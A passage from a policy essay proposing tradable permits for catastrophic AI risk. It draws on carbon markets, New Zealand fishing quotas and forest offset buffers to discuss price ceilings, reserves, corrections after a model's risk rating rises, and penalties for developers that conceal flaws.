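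If the average price of a RECLAIM permit rose above $15,000 a ton, the head of the agency that ran the market had to ask its board to consider changes, but the rules didn't cap the price. The board received South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) in January, when the price had already passed that level. In May the board took the large power stations out of trading and ordered them to install controls. It also charged them $15,000 for each ton above their own limits, and the agency spent the money on cutting pollution elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that power companies had overpaid for permits because high permit costs helped them justify higher electricity prices.

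The companies that most needed permits therefore got a price ceiling after all, but officials improvised it during a crisis. The same could easily happen in AI if all three developers finished much stronger models in the same few months. This is a good reason to write a ceiling into the law from the start.

### A floor and a ceiling together

In 1976, long before RECLAIM, the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed such a market, combining permits with a fee and a subsidy. A company that pollutes more than its permits allow pays the fee on each extra unit, and a company with unused permits receives the subsidy for each one. Companies would then remove any unit of pollution that costs less than the subsidy to remove, and none that costs more than the fee. The fee works as a price ceiling and the subsidy as a price floor, and economists call the pair a price collar.

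If the regulator chooses the two levels well, this combination can't do worse than permits alone or a tax alone, because each is a special case of it. It is an ordinary cap if there is no subsidy and the fee is prohibitive, and a $15 million tax if both are set at $15 million. Roberts and Spence wanted the price to follow the harm done by one more unit, so that it would rise with pollution.

Expected harm from catastrophe is the same for every risk unit, so by this reasoning the floor and ceiling should be equal. That would fix the price, as a tax would, which is what Weitzman's argument favors here. A gap makes sense if the legislature doubts the $15 million figure. A floor of $5 million and a ceiling of $20 million would reflect its judgment that a unit is worth removing for $5 million or less but not for more than $20 million. Between those prices, the cap would set the amount of risk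 allowed.

### California's price ladder

California's carbon market, which the state runs jointly with Québec, has a floor, two reserves and a ceiling. All four prices rise each year by 5% plus inflation.

| Level in 2026 | Price per ton | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Auction floor | $27.94 | Sells nothing below this price |
| Lower reserve | About $65 | Sells permits that it held back from the cap |
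| Upper reserve | About $84 | Sells more permits that it held back from the cap |
| Price ceiling | About $103 | Sells as many permits as companies need to comply |

The February 2026 auction cleared at the floor price of $27.94 (California Air Resources Board, *CA-QC Joint Auction Summary Results Report*, 2026), and companies did not buy all the permits (von Kaenel and Mulkern, *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction*, 2026). The price rose to $28.81 in May and $32.48 in August (Jones, *California's latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage*, 2026). In November it was $32.88 (Ministère de l'Environnement, *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction*, 2026).

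These prices are far below the reserve prices. Under the California Air Resources Board's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025), the state offers a reserve sale in any quarter after an auction price reaches 60% of the lower reserve price, or about $39. It also offers one every September, shortly before companies must surrender their permits. Selling reserve permits doesn't breach the cap, because the state took them from its yearly totals.

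At the ceiling price, the state first sells permits left over from earlier caps, then creates new ones when those run out. Only companies that still owe permits can buy them, and they can't resell them, so nobody can stock up in the hope of a profit. A 2017 law requires the state to spend the money on cutting emissions by at least one ton for every ton sold. The cuts must be ones that no other law requires and that wouldn't have happened anyway.

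The price has never come near the ceiling, so nobody knows how well this would work. The state would be looking for emissions cuts at $103 a ton when companies in the market had already made all the cuts they could at that price. It could probably find some in places the cap doesn't cover, such as forests or farms.

### Extra permits in the north-eastern states

Eleven states from Maine to Virginia limit carbon dioxide from power stations through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which began in 2009 (Courtin, 2026, *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*). Since 2014 these states have had a cost containment reserve, a limited stock of permits that they release when the auction price passes a trigger. Unlike California's reserves, this one is "in addition to the cap", and it equals a tenth of a state's yearly permits (Vermont Department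 of Public Service, 2026, *2025 Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Annual Report*).

RGGI's *CO2 Allowance Auctions Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) illustrates the rule with an auction of 100,000 permits. Without the reserve, the auction would clear at $13.50, above the trigger price of $13. The auctioneer adds permits from a reserve of 50,000 until the price falls to $13, which takes 48,000 permits. With a reserve of only 20,000, the price would fall only to $13.30.

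The states have sold reserve permits in seven of the thirteen years since 2014.

| Year | Trigger | Reserve permits sold | Auction price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.00 | 5 million (all) | $4.00 |
| 2015 | $6.00 | 10 million (all) | $6.02 |
| 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 million | $13.00 |
| 2023 | $14.88 | 5.6 million | $14.88 |
| 2024 | $15.92 | About 8 million (all) | $16.00 |
| 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 million (all) | $19.76 |
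| 2026 | $18.22 | 7.85 million (all) | $24.99 |

The states first sold allowances from the reserve in March 2014, just after they had lowered their cap by 45%, according to Breaking Energy's *RGGI Releases Results of First Carbon Auction Under New Cap* (2014). Acadia Center's *RGGI auction sets new highs, demonstrates need for climate and justice reforms* criticised the 2021 sale, saying it undermined the programme's environmental integrity. In December 2023, selling about half of the reserve's 11.25 million allowances was enough to hold the price at the trigger (RGGI (2023)).

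Since then the reserve has been too small. Companies bought all of it at the first auction of 2024, so none was left in June, when the price reached $21.03 (Acadia Center's *RGGI 64th Auction* (2024)). They bought the whole reserve again in March 2025 and in March 2026, when bidders wanted 3.3 times the permits on offer, according to RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026). The states have therefore allowed about a tenth more emissions than their base cap for three years in a row.

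With the 2026 reserve gone, the price rose to $35 in June (RGGI (2026)). Aton (2026) reported in *A Goldilocks moment for RGGI?* that many of the programme's supporters were relieved it wasn't higher. Virginia rejoined in July and added 1.15 million reserve permits for the rest of the year. The price still rose to $37.65 in September, according to Courtin, Goodman and Brindle (2026) in *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*.

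RGGI also has a reserve for low prices, the emissions containment reserve. If an auction would clear below a trigger price, the states other than Maine and New Hampshire withhold up to a tenth of their yearly permits to bring the price back up. Once they have withheld the full tenth, the price can fall further, but only to a minimum below which the states sell no permits.

In July 2025 the states agreed to change these rules from 2027. New York was the first to finalise its new regulations, in August 2026. The table leaves out Virginia's share of the 2027 reserves.

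| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum auction price | $2.69 | $9.00 |
| Trigger for withholding permits | $8.41 | Abolished |
| Lower cost reserve | 9 million permits at $18.22 | 11.75 million permits at $19.50 |
| Upper cost reserve | None | 11.75 million permits at $29.25 |

The Environmental Defense Fund's objection to the loss of the emissions containment reserve seems weak, because the states will withhold every permit, instead of a tenth of them, if the price falls below $9. They have promised to remove unsold permits from circulation, so low demand will tighten the cap permanently. California has generally offered its unsold permits again later.

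The group's other worry, that cost reserves of a fixed size could flood the market, is more serious. The cap will fall every year until 2037, while the reserves will stay the same size. RGGI's published figures imply a base cap of about 9 million tons in 2037, with up to 23.5 million reserve permits on top. The cap will have fallen by 89% since 2025 if companies buy no reserve permits, by 74% if they buy all of the lower reserve every year, and by 60% if they buy all of both reserves.

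Companies may well buy both reserves. The trigger prices will rise by 7% a year from 2027, but the September 2026 price was already above the higher one. If prices don't drop below $29.25, companies will buy all of both reserves in 2027 and the states will allow a third more emissions than their base cap.

An AI regulator could avoid the problem of a fixed reserve by setting the reserve as a percentage of each year's ceiling. RGGI's record suggests the regulator should expect to use the reserve often.

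### How often the price would reach a limit

Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, used only information available before California's market opened and found that the price was very likely to end up at the floor or the ceiling. People could predict only within a wide range how much companies would emit without a carbon price, and how much other policies would cut emissions. This uncertainty was much larger than any cut companies would make at a price politicians could accept. Trading could therefore balance supply and demand at a price between the floor and the ceiling only if emissions happened to fall within a narrow band.

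The same calculation for the three AI developers gives a similar result. With a floor of $5 million and a ceiling of $20 million, the price is between them only if the developers' risk before any abatement is between 400 and 700 units. Suppose that, before the market opens, this risk could be anything from 100 to 2,000 units, with every doubling equally likely. The price would then have a 46% chance of being at the floor, a 35% chance of being at the ceiling, and a 19% chance of being in between.

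A range from 100 to 2,000 is plausible, given how widely AI researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ. A price collar on AI risk would then work mostly like a tax with two possible rates, the floor price and the ceiling price, and the cap of 300 units would seldom determine how much risk developers took. Those two prices would matter more than the cap, though legislators would probably spend most of their time arguing about the cap.

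### A year in which safety costs twice as much

Suppose the developers start with 600 units, as before, but every cut costs twice what the regulator expected. Without a price ceiling, the permit price would rise to $30 million, and the developers would cut 300 units at a cost of $4.5 billion.

Suppose the law sets a price ceiling of $20 million per permit. No developer will pay more than that to remove a unit, so A cuts 100 units and B and C cut 50 each. These cuts leave 400 units of risk but only 300 permits, so the regulator sells another 100 permits for $2 billion. Everyone has obeyed the law, but the chance of a catastrophe that year is 0.4%, above the published cap of 0.3%. If costs stayed high for ten years, the total chance would be 3.9% instead of 3.0%.

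The price ceiling may still be the right policy. It reduces abatement costs from $4.5 billion to $2 billion, and the extra 100 units do $1.5 billion of expected harm at $15 million each, so the country is $1 billion better off. The ceiling is beneficial as long as a risk unit does less than $25 million of harm. At $34 billion a unit, the figure for the death of everyone in the United States, the extra permits would do $3.4 trillion of expected harm, and a $20 million ceiling would be far too low.

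Even with the lower valuation, the ceiling's advantage could disappear if cuts tend to be most valuable when they are most expensive, which is the case in which Kang favours a cap. If each assessed unit did two thirds more harm than usual in the expensive year, the ceiling would save nothing on balance.

A price ceiling also protects small developers, which is a substantial benefit in a market with three traders. In the sulphur section's example, B could shut A and C out by bidding slightly more than $40 million for every permit. With a ceiling of $20 million, A and C could buy the permits they needed from the regulator at that price, so B couldn't shut them out by outbidding them. A developer with permits to sell couldn't charge more than $20 million either.

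A price ceiling does not limit the size of the breach. If costs rose tenfold, the developers would cut only 40 units, leaving a total of 560. The price can also reach the ceiling because AI has become more dangerous. Suppose costs are normal but the risk before abatement is 900 units instead of 600. Without a ceiling, the price would again be $30 million. With the ceiling, the developers would cut 400 units and leave 500, so the public would face much more risk than the legal limit just when the danger had grown.

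People who trust the $15 million figure shouldn't mind this, since removing each remaining unit would have cost more than the harm it does. But they would probably have preferred a tax to a cap. A cap appeals mainly to people who don't trust the figure, and they have little reason to accept a ceiling based on it.

### Whether later cuts can repay the extra risk

California's rule about spending the money makes sense for carbon dioxide because much of what a power station emits today will still be in the air decades later. If the state removes a ton next year, or prevents one somewhere else, the atmosphere ends up almost as it would have been without the original ton. Smog harms people when they breathe it, so the fees that power stations paid in Los Angeles may have bought cleaner air later, but they did not help people who had already breathed the dirty air.

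Risk resembles carbon emissions in that it adds up over time. Using 400 units this year and 200 next year creates almost the same total risk as using 300 in each. A legislature that wants to limit total risk over many years could therefore let later cuts make up for exceeding the cap, provided that risk is assessed equally well in each year.

The legislature would have to commit itself in advance, though. Excess carbon emissions stay in the air and keep doing harm, but a year of excess risk leaves nothing to clean up if no catastrophe happens, and nobody can repay the harm if one does. After a breach without a catastrophe, a cut from 300 units to 200 costs as much as it would have without the breach and prevents no more harm. Developers will ask why they should pay for a danger that has passed, and the only justification is that the legislature promised to limit the total.

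The debt may also grow. Suppose the regulator takes each year's extra permits out of the next year's 300, and costs stay at twice the expected level. In the second year it issues 200 permits, but developers still use 400 at the $20 million ceiling, so it has to sell 200 more. In the third year it issues 100 and sells 300 more. The debt is then 300 permits, a full year's supply, and no government is likely to make developers go a year without permits to repay it.

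The regulator could instead use the $2 billion to buy cuts in the same year, as California's law suggests, but it couldn't buy enough from the three developers. They have already made every cut that costs less than $20 million, and removing the remaining 100 units would cost $2.5 billion. Even if the regulator paid each developer only what each cut cost, it would get about 83 units.

It might do better outside the market, for instance by paying for the screening of DNA orders or for stocks of vaccines, which make a biological attack less likely to succeed. Suppose this lowered the developers' combined risk from 400 units to 300. The developers would hold 100 permits they didn't need, and could use them to relax their own safeguards. To keep the benefit, the regulator would have to cancel 100 permits at the same time. Someone would also have to estimate how much the screening had reduced the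 risk, and judge whether the government would have paid for it anyway.

### Reserves, pauses and an honest range

If the reserve is set aside from within the cap, selling it never takes the total above the cap. The regulator could issue 250 permits and hold back another 50 to sell at $20 million each. In a normal year the developers would not buy from the reserve. They would pay $17.5 million for a permit and cut 350 units, which costs them about $810 million more than cutting 300 and prevents $750 million of expected harm, so the net cost of the reserve is only about $60 million. But the protection is modest, because the reserve keeps the price at $20 million or below only if costs rise by no more than a third. In the year when costs double, the developers buy all 50 reserve permits and the price still rises to $30 million.

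A reserve on top of the cap, as in the north-eastern states, gives more relief and limits how far the cap can be exceeded. The table compares the options in the expensive year.

| Rule | Permit price | Risk left | Abatement cost | Abatement cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | $30m | 300 | $4,500m | $9,000m |
| 250 permits, with 50 more in reserve | $30m | 300 | $4,500m | $9,000m |
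| 300 permits, with 50 more in reserve | $25m | 350 | $3,125m | $8,375m |
| 300 permits, unlimited sales at $20m | $20m | 400 | $2,000m | $8,000m |

In the last column, each unit counts as $15 million of harm. If each unit counted as $25 million of harm, unlimited sales would be no better than having no ceiling, and at higher values they would be worse.

A more drastic option is to stop AI development when the price reaches $20 million. This could hold the total at 300, but it wouldn't save developers any money, because a pause is an expensive way to cut risk. The pause might also have to be much longer than OpenAI's in the autumn of 2026, which lasted eleven days. Suppose that 150 of the 400 units would come from building new models, spread evenly over the year, and the rest from running existing ones, which a pause in development doesn't affect. Removing 100 units would then take an eight-month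 pause. If the price reached $20 million only at the end of June, stopping for the rest of the year would remove only 75 units.

Such a trigger would also be easy to abuse. A developer that had fallen behind could force its rivals to stop by buying permits until the price reached $20 million. A short pause on new training runs and releases would be more reasonable, giving the assessors time to find out why the price had risen. The regulator could then sell some reserve permits if the cause was expensive safety work, or refuse to if the assessors had found that the models were more dangerous than expected.

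Whatever form price relief takes, the government should publish the maximum risk it could allow. The north-eastern states do something similar when they say how far their emissions cap will fall with and without the reserves. A legislature that issued 300 permits and kept 50 more in reserve could announce a ceiling of 0.30% in ordinary years and 0.35% at most. It couldn't honestly announce a maximum if it offered unlimited extra permits, because nobody would know in advance how many it would sell.

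Once the government publishes the maximum, it hardly matters whether the reserve is inside the cap or on top of it. Issuing 300 permits with 50 on top is the same as setting a cap of 350 and holding 50 back. Regulators mislead people only if they call 300 the cap. The legislature should therefore decide the most risk it would accept in a bad year, then issue that number of permits minus the reserve. With a maximum of 350 units, the price would still reach $25 million if costs doubled. If politicians know they wouldn't tolerate that price, they should choose a higher maximum at the outset, when voters can still object to it.

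## New Zealand fishing quotas: when the safe total is revised

After a legislature publishes the most risk it will accept, it can still discover that it issued too many permits, or that one developer's model is four times as dangerous as its rating. New Zealand had the first problem with its fishing quotas. In October 1986 it gave fishing companies permanent, tradable quotas for most commercial species, each a right to land a fixed number of tonnes a year. Within three years, scientists had found that the safe catch of orange roughy, one of the country's most valuable fish, was a fraction of what the quotas allowed.

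### Fixed tonnages, for ever

Mace and Sissenwine (1992), in *ITQs in New Zealand*, explain why officials chose fixed tonnages. Companies would know exactly what they owned, which would encourage them to invest. Officials also thought the first catch limits were cautious, so they expected to earn money by selling extra quota as stocks recovered. If a limit had to fall, the government would buy quota back at the market price. Early plans included a special fund for this, financed by quota sales and an annual charge on quota holders, but the government spent the money on other things and never set up the fund.

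In the first buyback, at the start of the scheme, the government probably spent much of its money on fish that nobody would have caught. It paid NZ$42.4 million for the right to catch about 15,700 tonnes a year, and cut quotas by another 9,500 tonnes without paying cash. It had based each company's entitlement on that company's best past years, and Mace and Sissenwine suspect that companies also inflated their records, as European factories may have done before their carbon market opened. For snapper, the entitlements came to 12,200 tonnes, although boats had caught only 8,600 tonnes in the year before the scheme began.

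The guarantee became unaffordable because of orange roughy, which live far longer and breed far more slowly than scientists had assumed. The catch limit for the largest stock turned out to be three times the most optimistic estimate of what it could sustain. Mace and Sissenwine put the cost of buying back enough orange roughy quota at NZ$60 million to NZ$150 million. In *Te Ohu Kai Moana Trustee Ltd v The Attorney-General* (2025), a former official told the High Court of New Zealand that the cost might have reached hundreds of millions, and that by 1989 there was no political will to pay it.

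Parliament changed the quotas so that, from April 1990, each one entitled its holder to a share of whatever total catch the minister set. The government could then lower the total without buying back quotas, and companies would lose when it fell and gain when it rose. To win their agreement, the government froze the annual charge for five years and promised to pay the proceeds to companies whose quotas shrank. But much of that income came from orange roughy and the other species most likely to need cuts, so larger cuts left less money for compensation. The industry sued for NZ$150 million and settled out of court.

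### Who bore the loss

Some of the loss fell on people who had no part in the 1989 agreement. Companies that lost quota without payment in 1986 had been promised free quota whenever limits rose. At first this cost only the government, which gave away quota it could have sold. After 1990 the government had no new quota to give, so the law required other holders to give up some of theirs.

Suppose a fishery has a limit of 1,000 tonnes and a company holds a tenth of it. If the limit falls to 500 tonnes and later returns to 1,000, the company's catch should fall from 100 tonnes to 50 and then return to 100. But if someone else holds an old promise of 500 tonnes, the whole increase goes to them. The company is left with 50 tonnes, a twentieth of the limit, whereas it would have kept its full tenth if the limit had never changed.

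Māori were among those who lost quota this way. In 1992 they gave up their legal claims to commercial fishing rights in return for a settlement that included a tenth of existing quota, and the evidence showed that neither side fully understood that the law allowed this quota to be taken back. In March 2025 New Zealand's High Court declared that taking it without redress breached the settlement. An AI regulator that compensated developers with a first claim on future permits would create the same kind of obligation, which a later legislature could easily shift to companies that had never agreed to it.

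The fish stock also suffered. By late 1991 the government had cut the catch limit for orange roughy on the Chatham Rise, the main fishing ground, from 32,800 tonnes to 23,800, but scientists thought the stock could sustain only 7,000 to 9,000. The industry opposed further cuts, and the government postponed them, although it no longer had to pay for them. In 2025 the population in the eastern and southern part of the Chatham Rise was down to about 10% of its original size, according to Scoop's *Seamount Protection Considered To Protect Crashed Fish Stock*.

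The minister then cut the commercial limit for the wider fishery from 4,752 tonnes to 2,321 (Fisheries New Zealand, *Proposed spawning area closure to orange roughy fishing*, 2026). The industry was more willing this time, and had itself recommended lower limits for the Chatham Rise in 2023 (B2B News, 2025). The estimates are still uncertain after four decades of research. Dunn, Datta and Doonan found inconsistencies in the sonar surveys that they could not explain, and used two alternative measures of abundance instead (*Stock assessment of Chatham Rise orange roughy in 2025*, 2025).

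Defining quotas as shares of the total catch therefore solved the budget problem but only part of the political one. A government that must pay for each cut has a strong reason to doubt bad news about fish stocks, and New Zealand never bought back quota to lower a limit after the initial buyback. Even without that expense, a government can still give in to companies that would rather keep fishing.

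### A number of units or a share of the ceiling

Permits for AI risk differ from fishing quotas because the unit is the risk itself. If assessors discover that every model is twice as dangerous as they thought, the ceiling can stay at 300 units, and each developer needs twice as many permits. Developers therefore bear the risk of a bad estimate even if they hold a fixed number of permits. Permits for compute would work more like fishing quotas set in tonnes. The regulator would have to withdraw some whenever a unit of compute turned out to be more dangerous than estimated, and if it had promised to buy them back, it would face a bill like the one for orange roughy each time.

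The legislature might still need to lower the ceiling on risk, for example if it learned that the catastrophe would be worse than it had believed. Suppose the three developers hold permanent permits for 50, 125 and 125 units a year, and the legislature lowers the ceiling from 300 units to 200. With the running example's invented cost figures, the permit price rises from $15 million to $20 million, and the developers' yearly abatement cost rises by $1.75 billion.

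With fixed permits, the regulator has to buy back 100 units at $20 million each, which costs taxpayers $2 billion every year. The developers gain $250 million, so they have no financial reason to avoid discovering that the ceiling is too high. With shares, each developer loses a third of its permits, and together they bear the $1.75 billion cost. Someone who merely owns permits also loses a third of them, but a smaller fraction of their value, because scarcity raises the price. A holding of 100 permits worth $1.5 billion becomes 67 permits worth $1.33 billion.

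Shares are the better choice for permits that last many years, but one argument for them in New Zealand doesn't apply to AI. A fishing company with a share gains from restraint because the stock grows and next year's limit can rise. Restraint by AI developers doesn't make the public willing to accept more risk, so a share of the ceiling gives them no similar reward.

A developer also needs to know how many permits it has for the current year. Since 2001, New Zealand has separated a company's lasting share from its right to fish in a given year. On the first day of each fishing year, the share gives the company the right to catch a fixed number of kilograms, which it can use or sell. An AI regulator could do the same, so that a lower ceiling would take effect at the start of the next year. The regulator should also sell advance permits as shares.

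Tietenberg describes a compromise that gives holders more certainty. The government issues rights for a fixed term, such as thirty years, and reviews them every ten. Each review produces another thirty-year series, and holders of the old rights may switch early or keep them until they expire. Thirty years is much too long for AI, but three-year permits with a yearly review could work. The government would then have to honour an outdated ceiling for three years at most. American law gives it even more freedom, because an allowance under the sulphur statute is not a property right, so officials could withdraw part of it without paying compensation.

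### Forests that burned after California sold their carbon

Changing next year's permits does not reduce the risk that a developer has already imposed. California's carbon market has a comparable problem with forests. Forest owners earn credits for carbon stored in their trees, and polluters can use these credits in place of ordinary permits. If a forest burns after a polluter has used its credits to cover emissions, the stored carbon returns to the air.

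California keeps a shared reserve of credits called a buffer pool. Projects must deposit roughly 20% of their credits in it, depending on how risky each project is. When a forest burns, the state cancels credits from the pool to cover the loss, and the credits that polluters have used remain valid. The pool is supposed to cover losses for a hundred years.

Badgley, Chay and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, estimated that in less than ten years wildfires had used up at least 95% of the credits that projects had contributed to cover 100 years of fires. One tree disease, sudden oak death, could use up all the credits set aside for disease and insects. CarbonPlan (2023) calculated that fire losses up to the end of 2022 could reach 9.11 million credits, compared with about 6.5 million set aside to cover them. Later that year,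 CarbonPlan reported that a single project, Colville, had lost more than 5.5 million tons. Badgley (2024), in *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs*, reported that fires burned a record number of the programme's forests in 2024.

By the 2022 estimate, fires had used nearly a fifth of the whole pool. Further fire losses could draw on credits meant for other dangers, but that would leave less for those dangers, with most of the century still to come. A shared reserve works best when only a few members have losses in any one year, but a hot, dry summer can burn several forests at once.

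Errors in AI ratings could easily coincide in the same way. If the assessors use one method for all three developers and it misses a type of attack, all three ratings will be too low. A 20% reserve is enough if the true risk is a quarter higher than the risk covered by the permits in use, since 240 units would become 300. If the true risk is twice as high, the total is 480 units, which is more than the reserve can cover.

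### Developer B's model in August

Suppose developer B runs one model rated at 125 units a year and holds 125 permits. At the end of August, assessors discover that criminals can use the model in a way nobody had tested, and raise its rating to 500. They conclude that the model had posed this higher risk since January.

To cover the whole year, B needs 375 more permits. A and C started the year with only 175 between them. If developers surrender permits every month, A and C have surrendered 117 of those and have 58 left. B has surrendered 83 and has 42 left, so the whole market has 100 left.

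No trade or payment can bring the year's total back under the ceiling. At the new rate, B imposed 333 units in eight months, more than the ceiling for all three developers. Adding the 117 from A and C gives 450. The table shows what the year's total could be.

| From September 1 | Total risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Everyone carries on as before | 675 |
| B needs permits at the new rate, for future risk only | 550 |
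| B must also repay the missing permits in later years | 550 |
| As in the second row, but the regulator had kept 60 permits in a buffer since January | 490 |
| B withdraws the model and the regulator cancels its unused permits | 508 |
| All three developers shut everything down | 450 |

A true-up, a later correction of the permits owed, can restore the ceiling when errors are small and go in both directions. If assessors raised B's rating by 15 units and lowered C's by 15, C could sell B its spare permits and the total would be right. New Zealand lets fishing companies buy quota after landing the fish for much the same reason. But a true-up can't help when one developer's error is larger than all the other developers' permits combined.

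### What each correction can do

*Retroactive surrender* makes B pay for its past risk at the new rate. B owes another 250 permits for January to August, worth $3.75 billion at $15 million each. Those permits don't exist this year, so B has to take them from future years. If it surrendered all 250 next year, only 50 would be left for the three developers. On the original cost figures, the price would rise to $35 million, and A and C would pay heavily for B's mistake. Spreading the debt over five years would hold the price to about $17.5 million. As with a price ceiling, cutting the supply in later years makes sense only if the legislature has promised to limit total risk over many years.

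It also matters who made the mistake. If B gave the assessors everything they asked for and they misjudged the model, B will argue that it relied on an official rating. New Zealand's fishing companies made a similar complaint after the government sold or leased them hoki quota for NZ$53.2 million, following a single sonar survey that grossly overestimated the stock. B would almost certainly challenge a bill for billions in court, and it would have a decent case.

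*Forward-only correction* makes B cover its risk from September 1, with no adjustment for earlier months. To carry on unchanged, B needs 167 permits for the last four months. Even if it bought every permit left in the market, it would have only 100, so it must make the model safer or restrict who can use it. This immediately brings the rate of risk back to 300 units a year, which is the most urgent need. But B paid for only a quarter of the risk it imposed before September.

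A *buffer* is the only one of these methods that acts before anyone discovers the error. If the regulator issues 240 permits and never sells the other 60, upward revisions of up to 60 units leave the year's total within the ceiling. In this respect it is better than a buffer of forest credits, which compensates for carbon only after it has escaped. It is also fairly cheap. In the example, it raises developers' abatement costs by $990 million a year and prevents $900 million of expected harm. But B's excess is at least 250 units by the end of August, and covering that would mean holding back more than four fifths of the ceiling every year.

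*Mandatory withdrawal* stops the danger soonest. Anthropic's suspension of Fable in June 2026 showed that a developer can remove access within hours. Compared with carrying on, withdrawal on September 1 avoids 167 units, or $2.5 billion of expected harm at $15 million a unit, assuming that B also secures the model's weights. The regulator would also have to cancel B's 42 unused permits, because otherwise B could sell them to A and C and the year's total would return to 550.

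Not every upward revision should require withdrawal. If B can train a filter in two weeks that brings the model back to 125 units, the regulator could let B restrict access in the meantime instead of removing the model for everyone. A reasonable rule would give B a few days to bring its rate of risk down to what its permits cover, and require withdrawal if it failed. Ten days at the full new rate would expose the public to about 14 more units of risk.

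### Whether B would report the problem

So far the assessors have found the flaw themselves. B's own staff are more likely to find it first, because they know the model best. B can then tell the assessors, fix the flaw quietly or do nothing.

Under retroactive surrender, reporting the flaw costs B $3.75 billion for the past eight months. If B thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone else will find out, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $15 billion for reporting to be cheaper. In general, the penalty must exceed the cost of reporting divided by the chance of discovery. Retroactive surrender does at least remove the reward for delay, since B will owe permits for every month no matter when the flaw comes to light.

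Forward-only correction has the opposite effect. B faces little liability for the past, but each month it stays silent saves it 31 permits, worth about $470 million. B also profits from not testing, because a developer that runs no tests in the spring can't discover anything until the autumn. The regulator would therefore have to schedule tests and have outsiders run some of them.

A buffer that covers past errors makes reporting easy but encourages carelessness, because other developers share the burden. California partly deals with this by asking riskier projects for larger contributions. An AI regulator could raise contributions for developers whose ratings had often gone up, but each honest report would then raise the reporter's future contributions. It would be better to base contributions on things a developer can't hide, such as how new the model is or how many people use it.

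Automatic withdrawal gives B the strongest reason to keep quiet about a flaw when the model earns most of B's income. The threat is less harmful if B knows that the regulator will give it time to repair the model after a prompt report, but will withdraw the model immediately if B conceals the flaw.

Fisheries regulators face this dilemma because trawlers often catch fish for which their owners have no quota. If the charge for landing these fish is too high, crews will throw them overboard dead, and if it is too low, crews will go looking for more. *New Zealand's Quota Management System* (Lock and Leslie, 2007) describes the charge New Zealand uses, called a deemed value. Companies pay a provisional amount each month for excess catch and get it back if they obtain enough quota before the year ends. Otherwise they pay a higher final rate, which rises with the size of the excess. Since 2001,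 catching fish without quota has not in itself been an offence for a company with a fishing permit, but a company that fails to settle its account loses its permit for all species.

An AI regulator could adopt the same structure. B would report the flaw within a few days of finding it, pay a monthly charge on the risk its permits didn't cover, and get the money back if it obtained the missing permits by the end of the year. It would owe nothing more for the months before anyone at B knew. If assessors later found that B had hidden the flaw, it would owe permits for the whole period plus a penalty. This would mostly reward early reporting, though it would lead to disputes about who knew what and when. Protecting and rewarding staff who report concealment would help settle them.

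The regulator would still need the power to withdraw a model, because a charge alone wouldn't always be enough. Mace and Sissenwine found that even a charge equal to the full landing price of a fish sometimes failed to discourage companies from catching more, because they made so much money by processing it. B might similarly pay any plausible charge to keep a model that was helping it build the next one.

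### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose B has $2 billion. It can pay for 133 of the 250 missing permits, and any further debt makes no difference to it. A $15 billion penalty for concealment therefore deters B no more than a $2 billion one. A small developer with a dangerous model may take more risk than a rich one because it has less to lose.

The penalty may also be too large for a government to use. Tietenberg warns that officials might not impose unrealistically high penalties, and that companies will use every available appeal to fight them. If hospitals and government departments depended on B's model, ministers would have another reason to settle. Raising the chance of discovery is more promising. If access to B's logs and staff raised it from 25% to 75%, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from $15 billion to $5 billion. That is still more than B has, so the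 regulator would also need to forgive some of a developer's past debt if it reports promptly.

A deposit ensures that at least some of the money is there. B would pay it before releasing the model, get it back after withdrawing the model safely, and lose it for concealing a flaw. With forward-only correction and a 25% chance of discovery each month, a deposit of about $1.9 billion would cancel B's gain from staying silent for one more month. That is nearly all of B's money, and a smaller developer could not raise it. An insurer might provide a guarantee instead, but it would want to examine the model and would probably refuse to cover a developer that hid its test results.

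Taking future permits is an effective penalty for a company that is short of cash but wants to stay in business. The sulphur programme took future permits as well as imposing fines. B could repay its missing 250 permits by losing 50 a year for five years. If B went bankrupt, however, its creditors might sell the model to a company with no such debt. The law could attach the debt to the model, so that anyone who ran it would also have to surrender the missing permits. Buyers would then pay less for the model, and if the debt exceeded its value, nobody would buy it and the model would stay switched off.

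New Zealand also uses penalties that don't depend on how much money the offender has. When Mace and Sissenwine wrote, fines stopped at NZ$10,000, but a court could take the catch, the boat and the quota. A second offence within seven years could bring a ban of up to three years from any part of the fishing industry. The equivalents for AI would be to take the developer's permits and computers, and to ban executives from running another AI company if they concealed a flaw. An executive whose company is close to bankruptcy may fear such a ban more than another billion dollars of corporate debt.

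## Carbon rules at state borders, and AI development abroad

If a permit system makes AI work more expensive in one country, some of that work may move to developers abroad who need no permits. When a carbon cap shifts production in this way, economists call the resulting rise in emissions outside the cap "leakage". They have measured it in the north-eastern US states' carbon market, where power stations under the cap compete with uncapped ones just across the state line.

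### Electricity from Pennsylvania

From 2009, a coal-fired power station in New York needed permits under RGGI, but a gas-fired one in Pennsylvania did not. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that after the scheme began, RGGI states generated less power from coal, while gas-fired stations in the surrounding region generated more. The paper compared power stations in RGGI states with those in Pennsylvania and Ohio, which can easily send power to RGGI states, and with those in a control group of states that RGGI should not have affected.

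Shale gas was making gas-fired power cheaper everywhere in the same years, so the comparison had to allow for fuel prices. With that adjustment, *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), an early version of the work, found that RGGI's coal plants used 10 percentage points less of their capacity. Gas plants used 12 points more in Pennsylvania and 6 points more in Ohio.

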